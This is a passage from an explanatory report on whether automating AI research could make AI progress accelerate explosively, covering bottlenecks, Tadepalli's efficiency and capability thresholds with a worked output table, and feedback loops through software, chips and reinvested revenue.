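An algorithm can also approach a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Agents should help most with this kind of code because it is quick to test. Network designs may have much more room for improvement but are slow to test, so agents might quickly use up the easy gains in low-level code and leave a lab with the slower work of improving designs.

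METR (2026) cautions that agents could plausibly solve many textbook problems in training AI without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading labs use. Rapid progress on benchmarks that test agents on AI research could therefore fail to produce even a brief speedup in AI progress.

### Acceleration where answers are easy to check

In another version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that improve algorithms from those that matter in the wider economy. Only the first kind feeds back into AI progress. AI could therefore get better and better at improving AI, and at other tasks where a computer can check the answer, while its other abilities improve at an ordinary pace. Cunningham and colleagues expect this narrow acceleration to come before a broad one. It might bring solutions to long-standing mathematical puzzles and discoveries in computational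 chemistry while progress in messier fields remains slow.

Some steps could stay slow for lack of data. More efficient training might be enough to make AI superhuman at optimising code, which it can practise without people, while management or patient care might need examples that only real offices and hospitals can provide. Each gain in efficiency would then improve those last two skills less than the one before, even if the gains came faster and faster.

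It is less clear that AI research itself is easy to score. An agent can check whether a change lowers training costs, but it is much harder to score a choice about what a new model should be able to do. If better models depend on that choice, agents that are good only at easily scored tasks will improve the algorithms for a while and then stop producing much better researchers.

Narrow progress could also lead to broader progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system optimizing its benchmark scores might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery would reduce the shortage of data that had kept the acceleration narrow.

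### How fast does automation have to be?

Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is about whether AI must do every research task before progress can explode. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that it doesn't have to, as long as the human share of the work shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli objects to models that add up researchers as if they were interchangeable. In such models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI can improve separately in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of computing on those tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, and the numbers of people and chips are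 fixed.

The formula for research output gives the following results at σ = 0.5. Output is 1 when people work without AI, and the amount of AI labour is relative to theirs:

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 times the human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 |

In the top row, adding AI labour soon stops raising output because people still do half of the tasks. In the left-hand column, it makes no difference whether AI can do 90 or 99 percent of the tasks, because the lab doesn't have enough AI labour to spread over them. Output becomes very large only if both the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do increase.

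The condition for an explosion therefore has two parts. Efficiency has to grow faster than research effort:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

The human share of tasks also has to shrink quickly:

capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

The second condition is easier to meet when σ is high, because the remaining human tasks hold back the others less. With Tadepalli's central values (σ = 0.61 and research effort growing about 2.4-fold a year), the human share has to shrink by about 28 percent a year. At σ = 0.3, it would have to shrink by 45 percent a year.

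In Aghion and colleagues' example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth never explodes. Tadepalli reaches a different result by tying automation to the level of technology instead of to time. Each doubling of technology automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so faster progress brings faster automation. The human share of tasks never reaches zero, but the ceiling it imposes can rise quickly enough for progress to accelerate.

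Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold, based mainly on how fast the computing power needed for a given score on a science test has fallen. His estimate of capability returns is much higher, at 3.45. For that estimate, he has to infer the share of research tasks that humans still do, because nobody has a full list of the tasks and who does them. He uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than that and none longer. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software.

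That rate of automation looks too fast compared with Anthropic's records. Between February and August 2026, the share of the company's research work that AI didn't lead fell by about a quarter, whereas Tadepalli's rate would have cut it by about 70 percent. Putting Anthropic's figures into his formula gives capability returns of about 0.8, below the threshold. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's ratings measure something different from the time horizon and cover only the beginning of the process, but it suggests that capability returns may not be as safely above the threshold as 3.45 implies.

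Tadepalli's own uncertainty is also large. He varied the inputs over 200,000 simulations, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent and the capability condition in 85 percent. He warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and learning its true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

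The model has an important gap, which Tadepalli acknowledges. In the model, all computing power goes to running AI researchers, and experiments need none. A shortage of chips for experiments could therefore prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. The model also treats superhuman research taste only as greater efficiency at a task, so it may understate how much a brilliant AI researcher could do.

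### What better chips and more money add

AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, by helping to design better chips, and by earning money that pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse these feedback loops together and find that growth becomes explosive if the loops' combined strength overcomes diminishing returns, even if no single loop could do so.

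Suppose that making software 10 percent better speeds up software research by 7 percent, and that the same is true of chips and chip research. On its own, each field would improve at a falling percentage rate. Now suppose that a 10 percent gain in either field also speeds up research in the other by 4 percent. When both fields improve by 10 percent, research in each speeds up by 11 percent, so their percentage growth rates rise.

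In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. As in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, infinite growth is a sign that the model has broken down. The simulation is more useful for showing that a little automation outside software can matter a lot once software research is fully automated. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion in growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would limit progress.

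Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The chip production loop, which has the highest odds, is also the slowest to start because it depends on new factories that take years to build.

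Money could make up for a weak software loop in the same way. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the gain is 9 percent per point and the threshold is 15, so the software loop has a strength of nearly 0.6. It needs a strength of 1, so reinvested income would have to supply the other 0.4 or so. AI companies already spend some of their revenue on chips and data, but they get much of their funding from investors, who respond to expectations as well as to results.

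This loop also depends on people outside the labs. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.
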